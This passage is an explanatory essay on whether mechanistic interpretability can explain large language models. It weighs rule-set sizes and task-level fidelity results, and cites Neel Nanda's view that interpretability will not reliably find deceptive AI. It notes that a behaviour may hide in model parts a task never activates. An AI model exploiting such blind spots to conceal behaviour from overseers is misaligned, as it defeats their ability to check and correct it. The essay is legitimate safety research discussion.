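In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone will explain a large model by working up from its parts. The weights of such a model can take up terabytes, and there may be no explanation of them short enough for a person to understand. They recommend studying models as scientists study other complex systems, starting with high-level patterns.

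The number of rules needed to describe attention in GPT-2 small supports their doubts, even though the model is tiny by current standards. Each head's autoencoder has 2,048 output features, and the model has 144 heads. If every feature needs 100 rules, describing the attention takes about 29 million rules, while the attention layers themselves have about 28 million weights. Many features may need fewer rules, and some rules may be redundant, but a rule set of this size does not yet summarise the layers. Some of a model's knowledge can't be summarised without losing it. Suzuki and Wang's inequality shows this for text that a model recites from memory.

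But the number of weights doesn't determine how long an explanation of one behaviour must be. Gao and colleagues repeated their test on four tasks with models from several developers, including three sizes of one model with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Across all tasks and models, sixteen conditions gave a fidelity of 77.3% to 95.3%, always higher than 16 words from the text gave. The explanation can stay short because sorting texts into two classes uses only a little of what the model has learned. However, these models are small, and a fidelity of 77% leaves a good deal unexplained.

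Interpretability researchers have responded to the problem of size in different ways. Friedman and colleagues regard their rules as a first step and suggest combining them with more abstract descriptions of what larger parts of a model do. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes that he doesn't expect interpretability methods to establish with high confidence that a model is safe, but he thinks they are worth having as one of several imperfect safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal avoids the problem in principle, since software can check a program that nobody could read. But the program must still be exact, and Michaud and colleagues achieved that only for very small networks.

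Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is therefore much stronger against a readable account of a whole model than against a rule set for one task. A few conditions may be enough to explain how a model recognises spam. But they aren't enough to rule out some other behaviour, because it may depend on a part of the model that spam never activates.
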